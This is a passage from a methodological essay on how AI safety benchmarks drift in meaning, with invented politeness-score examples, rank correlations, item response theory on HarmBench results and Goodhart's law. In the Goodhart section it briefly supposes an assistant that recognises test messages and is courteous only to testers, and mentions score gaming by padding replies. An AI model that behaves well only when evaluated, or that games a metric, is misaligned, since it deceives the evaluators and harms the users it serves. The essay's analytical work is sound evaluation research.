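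### Applying the method to a metric

Take the invented politeness score again, and suppose that its creators published it and other researchers took it up.

The analyst first collects every paper that cites the founding paper, then searches full texts for the metric's name, because some papers use a dataset without citing it properly. The search will return many irrelevant documents. When Puy and colleagues searched for the crop claim, only 20% of the documents they found contained it, compared with about 70% for the water claim.

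The sample should then take a similar number of papers from each year. Popular benchmarks gain users so fast that a simple random sample would consist mostly of recent papers. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers reporting results on one robotics benchmark in March 2026 alone. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) aimed for about 1,500 papers per research community per year to handle uneven growth, but a study of one metric can use far fewer.

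Next, the analyst separates papers that report a score from papers that only mention the metric. A citation is a poor sign of use. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, points out that a dataset sometimes appears in a paper whose main contribution is something else, and that other researchers may cite the paper for that instead. Searching for names is also unreliable. Papers With Code linked a paper to a dataset when the dataset's name appeared several times in the text, and Koch and colleagues found these links so noisy that they dropped every one where the paper and dataset shared no task. Papers that only mention the metric are still worth coding as a separate group because they include surveys, where amplification happens.

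The analyst needs a fixed rule for extracting descriptions, or they will pick the most damning sentence. A simple rule is to take the first sentence in the paper that describes what the metric measures, along with its neighbours, and record which source it cites. Taking a second sentence from the methods section helps, since authors may describe a metric loosely in an introduction and precisely where they use it. Borrowed descriptions also seem to be concentrated in introductions. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* looked for citations in which authors had apparently relied on an intermediary without saying so, and found 49.1% of these suspected but unconfirmed cases in introductions.

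Two coders then compare each sentence with the requirement statement, separately and without seeing the paper's date. For the politeness score, whose founders wanted an assistant that does not treat users with contempt, the codes might be these:

| Code | Invented sentence from a citing paper |
|---|---|
| Original aim | "It tests whether an assistant treats irritable customers without contempt." |
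| Broader | "It measures user safety." |
| Narrower | "It counts courteous phrases in replies to 500 English messages." |
| Different | "It measures how satisfied customers are." |
| No description | "We also report politeness." |

Liu and colleagues' classification of citation errors uses similar divisions, including over-generalization, over-specific claims, and claims for which the source has no evidence. In the table, however, "narrower" isn't necessarily an error. The invented sentence in that row accurately describes the dataset and scoring rule but leaves out the purpose. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) draws a related distinction between defining a task by the relationship it is supposed to capture and defining it as whatever input-output pairs the dataset contains. Authors who use the second kind of definition no longer claim that the score represents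 anything beyond performance on the dataset.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. The analyst samples 100 papers that report a politeness score and describe it in some way, 40 from the first years after its release and 60 from later ones. Thirty of the 40 early papers name the original aim, which is 75%. Only 24 of the 60 later ones do, which is 40%. The share has fallen by 35 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two shares is

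$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of papers. This gives $0.35 \pm 0.18$, or a fall of about 17 to 53 points. The fall is probably real and its size is quite uncertain. A plot by single years would be less certain still, because with 20 papers in a year a share near one half has a margin of about 22 points either way. It is safer to compare a few longer periods, fixed before anyone starts coding.

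The coders agreed on 85 of the 100 papers about whether the sentence names the original aim. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each coder says yes. If one coder said yes to 54 papers and the other to 55, then $p_e = 0.54 \times 0.55 + 0.46 \times 0.45 \approx 0.50$, and kappa is about 0.70.

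By a common convention, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Trained people seldom do much better on material like this. Liu and colleagues' annotators reached 0.763 on one set of 15 citations and 0.634 on another of 49. But the label offers only limited reassurance, because kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If both coders had said yes to about 90 papers, the same 85 agreements would have given a kappa below 0.2.

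A more useful check is whether the 15 disputed papers could change the conclusion. Suppose six are early and nine are late, and after discussion the coders counted three of the early ones and four of the late ones as naming the aim. If they had instead counted none of the six early papers and all nine late ones, the shares would be 27 of 40 and 29 of 60. The fall would shrink to 19 points, with an interval from about 0 to 38. The finding therefore holds under most ways of settling the disputes, but under the least favourable one there could be no real fall. The analyst should publish the disputed sentences so that others can judge them.

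### What else could explain the fall

Perhaps each group of researchers describes the metric much as it did before, but new groups have started using it. Suppose that AI safety researchers wrote 32 of the 40 early papers, and that 27 of those named the original aim, as did three of the other eight. Suppose also that safety researchers wrote only ten of the 60 later papers, eight of which named the aim, and that developers of customer-service software wrote the other 50, 16 of which named it. The share of papers naming the aim would then have fallen from 84% to 80% among safety researchers and from 38% to 32% among everyone else. Nearly all of the 35-point overall fall would come from the change in who uses the metric.

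This still counts as construct drift, because readers who come across the metric today will usually see the newer description. But the remedy is different, because the safety researchers don't need correcting. A note to the field that borrowed the metric might help a good deal. Koch and colleagues' results on borrowed datasets suggest that this situation is common, so the analyst should record each paper's field along with its year.

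Using a language model to code hundreds of sentences can also produce a false trend or hide a real one. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 1,453 citations, along with the relevant passages from the cited papers, and had them label each citation as correct or as one of nine kinds of error. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over all the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. When the labels were reduced to correct or incorrect, the models averaged 94.5 out of 100 with step-by-step reasoning switched on, but they averaged only 53.5 on the full set of labels.

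The models did worst on the kinds of error that matter most to a study of drift. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.28 and 0.53 for over-generalization, such as turning a finding about Twitter into one about all social media, and between 0.19 and 0.43 for citations that the source only partly supports. Easy material also helped them do well on the simple question, since nearly half of the incorrect citations had no support in the source at all. Annotators had written many of the errors on purpose, and real ones may be subtler. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Xiang, 2026) notes that older detectors based on similar wording also struggle with nuance.

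Liu and colleagues also noticed in the models' reasoning that when a citing sentence contained a wrong name or a garbled technical term, the models tended to correct it silently and then judge the corrected version. A model familiar with the politeness benchmark might likewise read the meaning its creators intended into a later author's loose phrase. It seems reasonable to use models to find the relevant sentences and discard papers that never describe the metric, but to have people do the coding.

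High agreement among human annotators doesn't show that a machine's labels are correct. Three annotators checked a sample of the relations between papers that Muntakim and colleagues' software had inferred. They agreed well with one another (multi-rater kappa of 0.74), and by majority vote, they judged about a fifth of the software's labels to be wrong.

Finally, a new description may be a correction. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) lists changes of method, corrections and replacements across several well-known benchmarks, and treats each result as belonging to a particular version. If the politeness score's creators had replaced their grading rule with one that detects condescension, later authors should describe the score differently. The analyst therefore needs to note which version each paper used and the evidence given for its description. A new description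 is probably a correction if it rests on a revised scoring rule or a validation study, and probably drift if it rests only on the founding paper, which describes the metric differently.

Researchers rarely say that they are correcting anyone. Only 1.5% of the relations in Muntakim and colleagues' corpus were disputes, so the codes are a better signal than open disagreement. In the worked example, 36 later papers do not name the original aim. If most of them describe the score as "user safety", they have broadened its meaning without evidence. But if most describe it as a count of courteous phrases, perhaps because someone showed that condescending replies pass the test, the same 35-point fall means the field has become more honest about what it measures.

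## Testing with model scores what the metric measures now

To learn what the scores reflect, an analyst needs a table with one row per model and columns for the metric, other tests with the same aim, and tests of general ability. Some of the analysis also needs item-level results, which show which questions each model passed.

Much of the work consists of comparing rankings, because a five-point gap on one test need not mean the same as a five-point gap on another. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If $n$ models have no tied ranks, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, then

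$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

### Does the score follow general capability?

If a politeness score rises only because newer assistants are better at everything, a buyer learns little from it that a general exam wouldn't show. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked many safety benchmarks for this problem, using dozens of models. Those models date from the era of Llama 2 and Mixtral, so the numbers below are out of date, but later researchers still use the method.

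They began with twelve capability tests, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They put the scores in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then found the direction along which the models differed most, $PC_1$. A model's capability score is its position along that direction:

$$C_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

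Among chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the twelve tests. The last step was to compute Spearman's correlation between $C$ and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark oriented so that a higher score meant a safer model.

To judge what counts as high, Ren and colleagues noted that the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. About half the safety benchmarks had high correlations, TruthfulQA among them, and the results varied widely:

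| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Social-bias questions whose passage gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Social-bias questions whose passage doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
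| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. BBQ shows how this can happen without anyone altering a dataset. Its creators included disambiguated questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, reported accuracy on the disambiguated questions as a safety result.

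The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues scored the same kind of predictions in two ways. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, correlated with accuracy at 0.955 across chat models. Root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.201. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts:

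$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p_c - c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}},$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $p_c$ the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Take two invented models, both perfectly calibrated. One is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, and the other does the same at 60%. Their calibration errors are both zero, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. Anyone who compares models by Brier score is therefore mostly comparing their accuracy.

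Ren and colleagues conclude that weapons-knowledge tests are not prone to safetywashing. They are right about incentives, since a developer can't improve the score by training a bigger model. But a correlation of −0.88 with capability tells us as much about what the score reflects as a correlation of 0.88 would, because the test still ranks models largely by capability, in reverse order.

### Safety may properly rise with capability

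One objection is that some safety properties ought to improve as models become more capable. A more capable assistant may misread fewer customers and so insult fewer of them. In that case, a valid politeness score should correlate highly with capability.

Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They write that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and correlates highly with capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property, and researchers may do better to work on problems that scale won't solve. But a developer can't present the gain as the result of separate safety work.

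Later results differ on how strongly safety correlates with capability. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely computer-using agents plan long tasks, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer, though it excluded runs in which the agent failed to execute the task. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a general rating of model quality. The correlation seems to depend on the behaviour being tested, so an analyst has to compute it for the specific metric being checked.

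It also depends on the scoring rule, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found with R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. When they scored models by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71. When they counted only how often models recognized safe records, it was 0.16. R-Judge's headline measure, F1, has a further weakness. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

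$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi},$$

which for R-Judge is 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. Working out what a thoughtless policy would score takes a minute and needs no model at all.

A common response to the capability problem is to remove the effect of capability from the scores. Wang and colleagues converted each score to ranks, removed the part that capability ranks predicted, and correlated the remainders. After this adjustment, AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports interpreting AgentHarm only as a measure of that compliance.

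Subtraction doesn't answer the objection. If capability really does make an assistant more respectful, then subtracting the effect of capability from the scores also subtracts some of the respect. Correlations can't separate the two explanations, however many models are included, so the analyst has to change either capability or respect and hold the other fixed. For example, they could instruct a strong model to treat customers with contempt and then rerun the politeness test. If the score stays high, the test rewards something that capable models do whether or not they respect the user.

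### Do tests with the same name agree?

A low correlation with capability shows that a metric isn't measuring capability, but not what it does measure. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) correlated benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had found largely separate from capability with each other. Many of the correlations were very low, with the clear exception of those among three jailbreak tests.

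The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to examine such patterns in 1959. Tests of the same attribute should agree even when their methods differ, which they called convergent validity. Tests of different attributes should agree less, even when their methods are the same, which is discriminant validity. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a shared label, such as "refusal", "bias" or "reasoning". After dropping four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended on details of answer formatting, they averaged Spearman's correlation over every pair with the same label:

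$$\text{convergence}(L) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij},$$

where $k$ is the number of benchmarks labelled $L$. They did the same for pairs with different labels.

Correlations among safety benchmarks were weakest for refusal, bias and safety detection, where they were often near zero or negative. Two tests of "refusal" can therefore rank the same models in unrelated orders. Among capability benchmarks, by contrast, reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with each other, so the two labels didn't distinguish separate abilities.

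What the benchmarks share in method turned out to matter more than what they share in name. Desai and colleagues sorted a subset of benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program matches against a key, and free answers that a language model grades. They then predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format:

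$$\rho_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{concept}}\, S_{ij} + \beta_{\text{format}}\, T_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $S_{ij}$ and $T_{ij}$ record similarity of concept and of format. The coefficient was 0.138 for concept and 0.275 for format. When the researchers distinguished only between tests with a language-model grader and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

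Bias tests had the same problem. Scores on a test's gender questions agreed better with scores on its own race questions than with scores on another test's gender questions. So if two politeness tests both use a language model as grader, their agreement may come from the grader. Agreement between a graded test and a count of customer complaints, for example, would be much better evidence that the test measures politeness.

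#### Checking a single label

Desai and colleagues also devised a relabeling statistic for a benchmark whose name looks doubtful. Let $b$ be the benchmark, $L$ the other benchmarks with its present label, and $H$ those with a rival label. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j \in H} |\rho_{bj}| \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{j \in L} |\rho_{bj}|.$$

A positive value means that $b$ ranks models more like the rival group. For accuracy on BBQ, with "reasoning" as the rival to "bias", $R$ was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This may be because bias and poor reasoning can lead to the same wrong answer. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to choose who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model might pick John because it is biased or just because it reasons badly.

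The method can confirm a benchmark's label as well as challenge it. It confirmed the label of OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, meaning the refusal of requests that are in fact harmless. OR-Bench's statistics against reasoning, knowledge and comprehension ranged from −0.62 to −0.52.

Both findings have limits. The statistic is a difference, so a benchmark can lose its label because the other tests in its group measure disparate things, as the bias tests do to some extent. Desai and colleagues also didn't control for general ability, which may pull many tests toward the capability groups. The rivals they chose for OR-Bench were all capabilities. Refusal of harmful requests would have been the closest rival, since models that refuse more of these requests tend to do worse on over-refusal. The statistic uses absolute values, so that strong inverse correlation would count as affinity.

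*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) averaged scores from HarmBench, another refusal benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and the hard part of OR-Bench. The three had an average correlation of −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench score made all three point in the same direction on one scale, which the paper calls refusal strictness. Averaging the scores without this reversal cancels out part of what they have in common. On this evidence, OR-Bench may deserve its own name and still lie on the same scale as the refusal tests.

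### A worked example with five models

The ranks here are invented. Five assistants take the politeness test, a second politeness test from another laboratory, and a set of capability tests. Rank 1 is the highest score.

| Assistant | Politeness score | Second politeness test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

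The squared differences in rank between the two politeness tests are 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 8. With $n = 5$, the correlation is $1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. Only B and C swap places between the rankings by politeness score and by capability, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

In this pool, scores on a general exam predicted the politeness ranking better than scores on the other politeness test did. The politeness score is therefore weak evidence that a developer did special work on courtesy, because capability alone would produce nearly the same order.

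Five models are too few to conclude that the score measures capability and should be renamed. If the models were ranked at random, 21 of the 120 possible rankings would give a correlation of 0.6 or more, and 5 would give 0.9 or more. Two swaps would also reverse the comparison. If C and E traded places on the second politeness test, and A and C traded places on capability, the correlations would become 0.8 with politeness and 0.7 with capability.

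There is a subtler reason for caution. The second politeness test correlates with capability at only 0.2. We can use this to estimate how well the two politeness tests agree once capability is out of the way:

$$\rho_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xz}\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.9 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.96}} \approx 0.98.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the politeness tests and $z$ is capability. The small part of the politeness score that capability doesn't explain matches the second test almost perfectly, so the score seems to mix capability with something else that both tests measure. That could be respect for users, or it could be that the model grading both tests gives higher scores to responses that say "thank you". With only five assistants, the match could also be a coincidence.

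### Models come in families

Real studies have more than five models, but models from one developer share data and training methods, so ten of them provide fewer than ten independent observations.

Wang and colleagues show how a correlation based on few models can mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing safe records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. Leaving out one developer's models from the full set gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on the developer.

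The usual remedy is to estimate how much a result varies by randomly drawing whole developers or model families, with all their models, instead of individual models. Desai and colleagues did this with their 53 models, which came from 31 families, and the interval for BBQ stayed above zero. Wang and colleagues did it for the association of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, and got an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. That association is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to rely on.

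A developer's name is only a rough guide to which models are related. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a tool that infers lineage from models' outputs. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as a variant of that gene, then computes a genetic distance between models. An analyst could use these distances to form the groups for resampling. This makes the uncertainty estimate more accurate, but it can't add independent models to a pool that has few.

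### How many attributes stand behind one score?

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, examines the results within a single test, which comparisons between whole tests do not. It uses individual passes and failures to check whether a score such as politeness combines separate tendencies.

Suppose each model has some level $\theta$ of an attribute, and each question has a difficulty $b$. A model is more likely to pass when $\theta$ is well above $b$. Questions also differ in discrimination, $a$, which is how sharply they separate models just above the difficulty from those just below. The standard model combines these as

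$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

When $\theta = b$ the chance of passing is 50%. When $\theta$ exceeds $b$ by 1, it is 73% for a question with $a = 1$ and 88% for one with $a = 2$. A computer estimates all the values together from the table. Some versions fix $a$ at the same value for every question, and others add a floor $c$ for passes that need none of the attribute:

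$$P(\text{pass}) = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

The advantage over a raw total is that the method can tell hard questions from *different* questions. If a model fails a group of items that are merely harder, a single $\theta$ still predicts the pattern. If it fails them while weaker models pass, one $\theta$ won't do, and the model needs several levels, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_D$:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{D} a_k(\theta_k - b_k)\right).$$

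More attributes always fit the existing data at least as well, so the fair comparison is on results that the computer hasn't seen. The analyst hides a fifth of the table, fits each version to the rest, and measures how well it predicts the hidden cells. The usual measure is log-loss,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, $p_i$ is the predicted chance of a pass and $N$ is the number of hidden cells. Lower is better.

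#### HarmBench under this test

Stewart and colleagues used this method to find that no single tendency to refuse accounts for HarmBench scores. They took HELM Safety's results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Two language models grade each reply in HELM Safety, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave full marks. HarmBench sorts the items into 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests inside a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

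The best one-attribute version, which included a floor for passes, had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with one attribute for each of the three named types reached 0.258. For comparison, predicting the overall pass rate of 67% for every cell would give about 0.63. A log-loss of 0.322 corresponds to a typical probability of 72% for the actual outcome, and 0.258 to about 77%. The gain is moderate, but the three-attribute version did better in all five random splits of the data.

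Seven attributes, one for each of HarmBench's subject areas, did about equally well at 0.255. The data therefore reject the hypothesis of a single attribute, but they don't show how many attributes there are.

Much of the separation comes from copyright. The estimated attributes for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. That makes sense, because whether a model recites a protected text depends heavily on whether it memorized it. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two attributes still predicted better than one, but only narrowly (0.278 versus 0.293). They used a one-attribute version without the floor here because it is a special case of the two-attribute version. On the full set, it had done far worse (0.470) than the one-attribute version with a floor, so a stronger one-attribute version might close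 some of the remaining gap. The results make a strong case against averaging copyright with the rest, but a weaker one for splitting direct from contextual requests.

#### Do equally able models get equal results?

The same fitted model allows a check of measurement invariance between groups of models. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared results on each item only within a band. For band $s$, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the passes and failures of one developer's models, $C_s$ and $D_s$ those of the other's, and $N_s$ the total. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

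$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}.$$

A value of 1 means that equally able models from different developers have the same odds of passing the item. To decide how far from 1 was too far, the researchers simulated 5,000 tables in which the developer made no difference.

When Stewart and colleagues used one overall ability estimate, 13 items exceeded the threshold. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright items, only one did. If one developer's models earn their total mainly on copyright items and the other's mainly on dangerous requests, two models with equal totals, one from each developer, will differ on nearly every copyright item. Those items will look unfair even though the problem is the total. Stewart and colleagues add that the narrower estimates come from the same items being tested and could hide real differences between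 developers, so the drop from 13 to one doesn't rule out such differences.

A study of drift would naturally compare older and newer models. If a polite refusal now passes an item that used to require courtesy, newer models should pass it more often than older ones with the same estimated politeness. However, this check only finds items that have shifted relative to the others. If every item now rewards refusals equally, the politeness estimates shift too and no item stands out, so detecting the change requires evidence from outside the test.

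For the HarmBench results, Stewart and colleagues used HELM's graders. They didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier, which might give a different pattern.

### A composite need not have one dimension

Some useful scores aren't meant to reflect a single attribute. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. Doctors can use the total to identify a baby who needs help even if the signs don't rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues raise this example as an objection to their own item-level method.

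*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) distinguishes reflective measures from formative ones. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the answers, as a tendency to refuse would cause refusals. In a formative measure, the answers make up the construct, as separate health signs make up a newborn's condition. Testing for a single dimension is therefore a fair way to check a claim about a reflective measure, but it is irrelevant to a claim about a formative one.

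So whether the evidence undermines HarmBench depends on the claim being made. It counts against the reflective claim "This model has a stronger tendency to refuse harm," but not against the formative claim "This model passed more items on our list of harms." The creators of a formative score still have to justify what is on the list and how much weight each part gets, because they can't derive either from the data.

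The weights matter most when the parts rank models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for complete agreement. $W$ was 0.10, about what chance would produce. An average of the four would still rank one model safest, but different weights could easily put another first. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves more generally that when items depend on more than one dimension, two systems can have identical totals and different profiles across those dimensions, so a hospital concerned about one particular harm needs the profile.

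Assuming a single dimension may be reasonable for capability tests. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may dominate language models' results across many tests because the models all begin by learning to predict internet text, and it checks this idea on MMLU. The idea fits what Desai and colleagues found for reasoning and knowledge, but it gives no reason to expect a single dimension for refusal, which developers train in different ways after that first stage.

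### Holding the test conditions fixed

All these methods describe a metric at one moment. To find drift, an analyst has to compare their results on older and newer models. Desai and colleagues did this by splitting their pool into 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it. Their main findings held in both halves, so weak agreement among safety benchmarks isn't just an effect of recent models. They don't report that any specific metric changed its meaning between the two periods.

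Reusing old scores from published papers saves effort but works only if the test conditions were the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much the conditions can matter. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored replies. Each model answered either directly or through a scaffold, software that wraps the model in extra steps. One scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticize the answer. A third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, had separate calls to the model answer each part, and combined the results.

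The first two scaffolds each lowered the average safety rate by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that loss may have little to do with safety, because three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras restored the options for a subset of questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

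He therefore compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions on five of the models. The open-ended versions gave safety rates 4.8 points higher on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, but scores 9.2 points lower on MMLU. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the others, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grading. This makes them a poor measure of how the models' behaviour changed, but they do give a good idea of the error someone would make by comparing an old multiple-choice score with a new open-ended one.

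The order of the models changed too. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice format, with 57.1% of its answers resisting the user's view, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in the open-ended format, with 75.0%. Using a correlation between rankings therefore doesn't protect against the effects of a change in format.

An analyst also can't correct for the conditions by adding a fixed number of points. On identical sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras had built his software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, but map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when he excluded that model. He also estimated how reliably an average of the four benchmarks would rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.251. The interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be nearly useless or quite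 good.

An analyst who suspects drift should therefore rerun the older models rather than copy their published scores, with the same prompts, answer format, scaffold and grader used for the new ones. This is usually possible for open models. If a developer has withdrawn an older model, its published score may be the only one available, and a difference from today's scores could come from the models or from how people tested them.

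## Testing what optimization did to the metric

Correlations among existing models show what a metric reflects today, but not whether it will still reflect the same thing once developers train toward it or use it to decide which models to release. Pressure to raise scores can also build up without anyone training on the test. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how a research field gradually ties its methods to its benchmarks, until researchers still working on a mature benchmark are trying to gain the last hundredth of a percent. The analyst therefore needs to find out whether models got better at meeting the requirement as their scores rose.

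### How pressure separates a score from its requirement

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

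Donald Campbell, one of the psychologists behind convergent validity, argued more broadly that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. By this argument, known as Campbell's law, training on a politeness score could make the score uninformative and also make the assistant worse for customers, who would have to read two apologies before reaching an answer.

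Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- *Regressional*: choosing high scorers also selects for error. If a company tests fifty assistants and releases the one with the best politeness score, that assistant probably owes part of its lead to easy messages or a lenient grader.
- *Extremal*: optimization pushes models into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary assistants, those that apologize more may really be more considerate, but nobody has observed that relationship in an assistant whose replies are half apology.
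- *Causal*: someone changes the score by a route that doesn't affect the goal. Software that adds "thank you" to every reply raises the score and leaves the assistant's treatment of customers as it was.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with goals of its own exploits the metric. An assistant that recognizes test messages could be courteous to testers and contemptuous to everyone else.

An imperfect metric always produces some regressional error, but an analyst can estimate its size in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

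### What a high score implies

The regressional mechanism has a simple model. Let the metric $M$ equal the requirement $R$ plus an independent error $E$, with both $R$ and $E$ normally distributed around zero. The expected level of the requirement at a score of $m$ is then

$$\text{expected } R \text{ at } M=m \;=\; m\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(R)}{\mathrm{var}(R)+\mathrm{var}(E)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, a score of 3 implies an expected $R$ of 1.5. If the error variance is three times the other, the same score implies an expected $R$ of 0.75.

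That comparison slightly exaggerates the harm, because noisier scores are more spread out, which makes a 3 easier to reach. Suppose $R$ has a variance of 1 and a company picks an assistant two standard deviations above the average score. It can expect an $R$ of about 1.4 if the error has the same variance as $R$, and 1.0 with the larger error. Selecting for the score helps in both cases, but $R$ rises by less than the score does.

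Training can break this pattern. Suppose a developer teaches every assistant to add courteous phrases, which raises $E$ by 2 but does not change $R$. The average assistant's score rises from 0 to 2. Someone who applied the formula with equal variances would infer that its $R$ had risen to 1, when it is still 0. A trained assistant that scores 3 has an expected $R$ of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for an untrained assistant with the same score.

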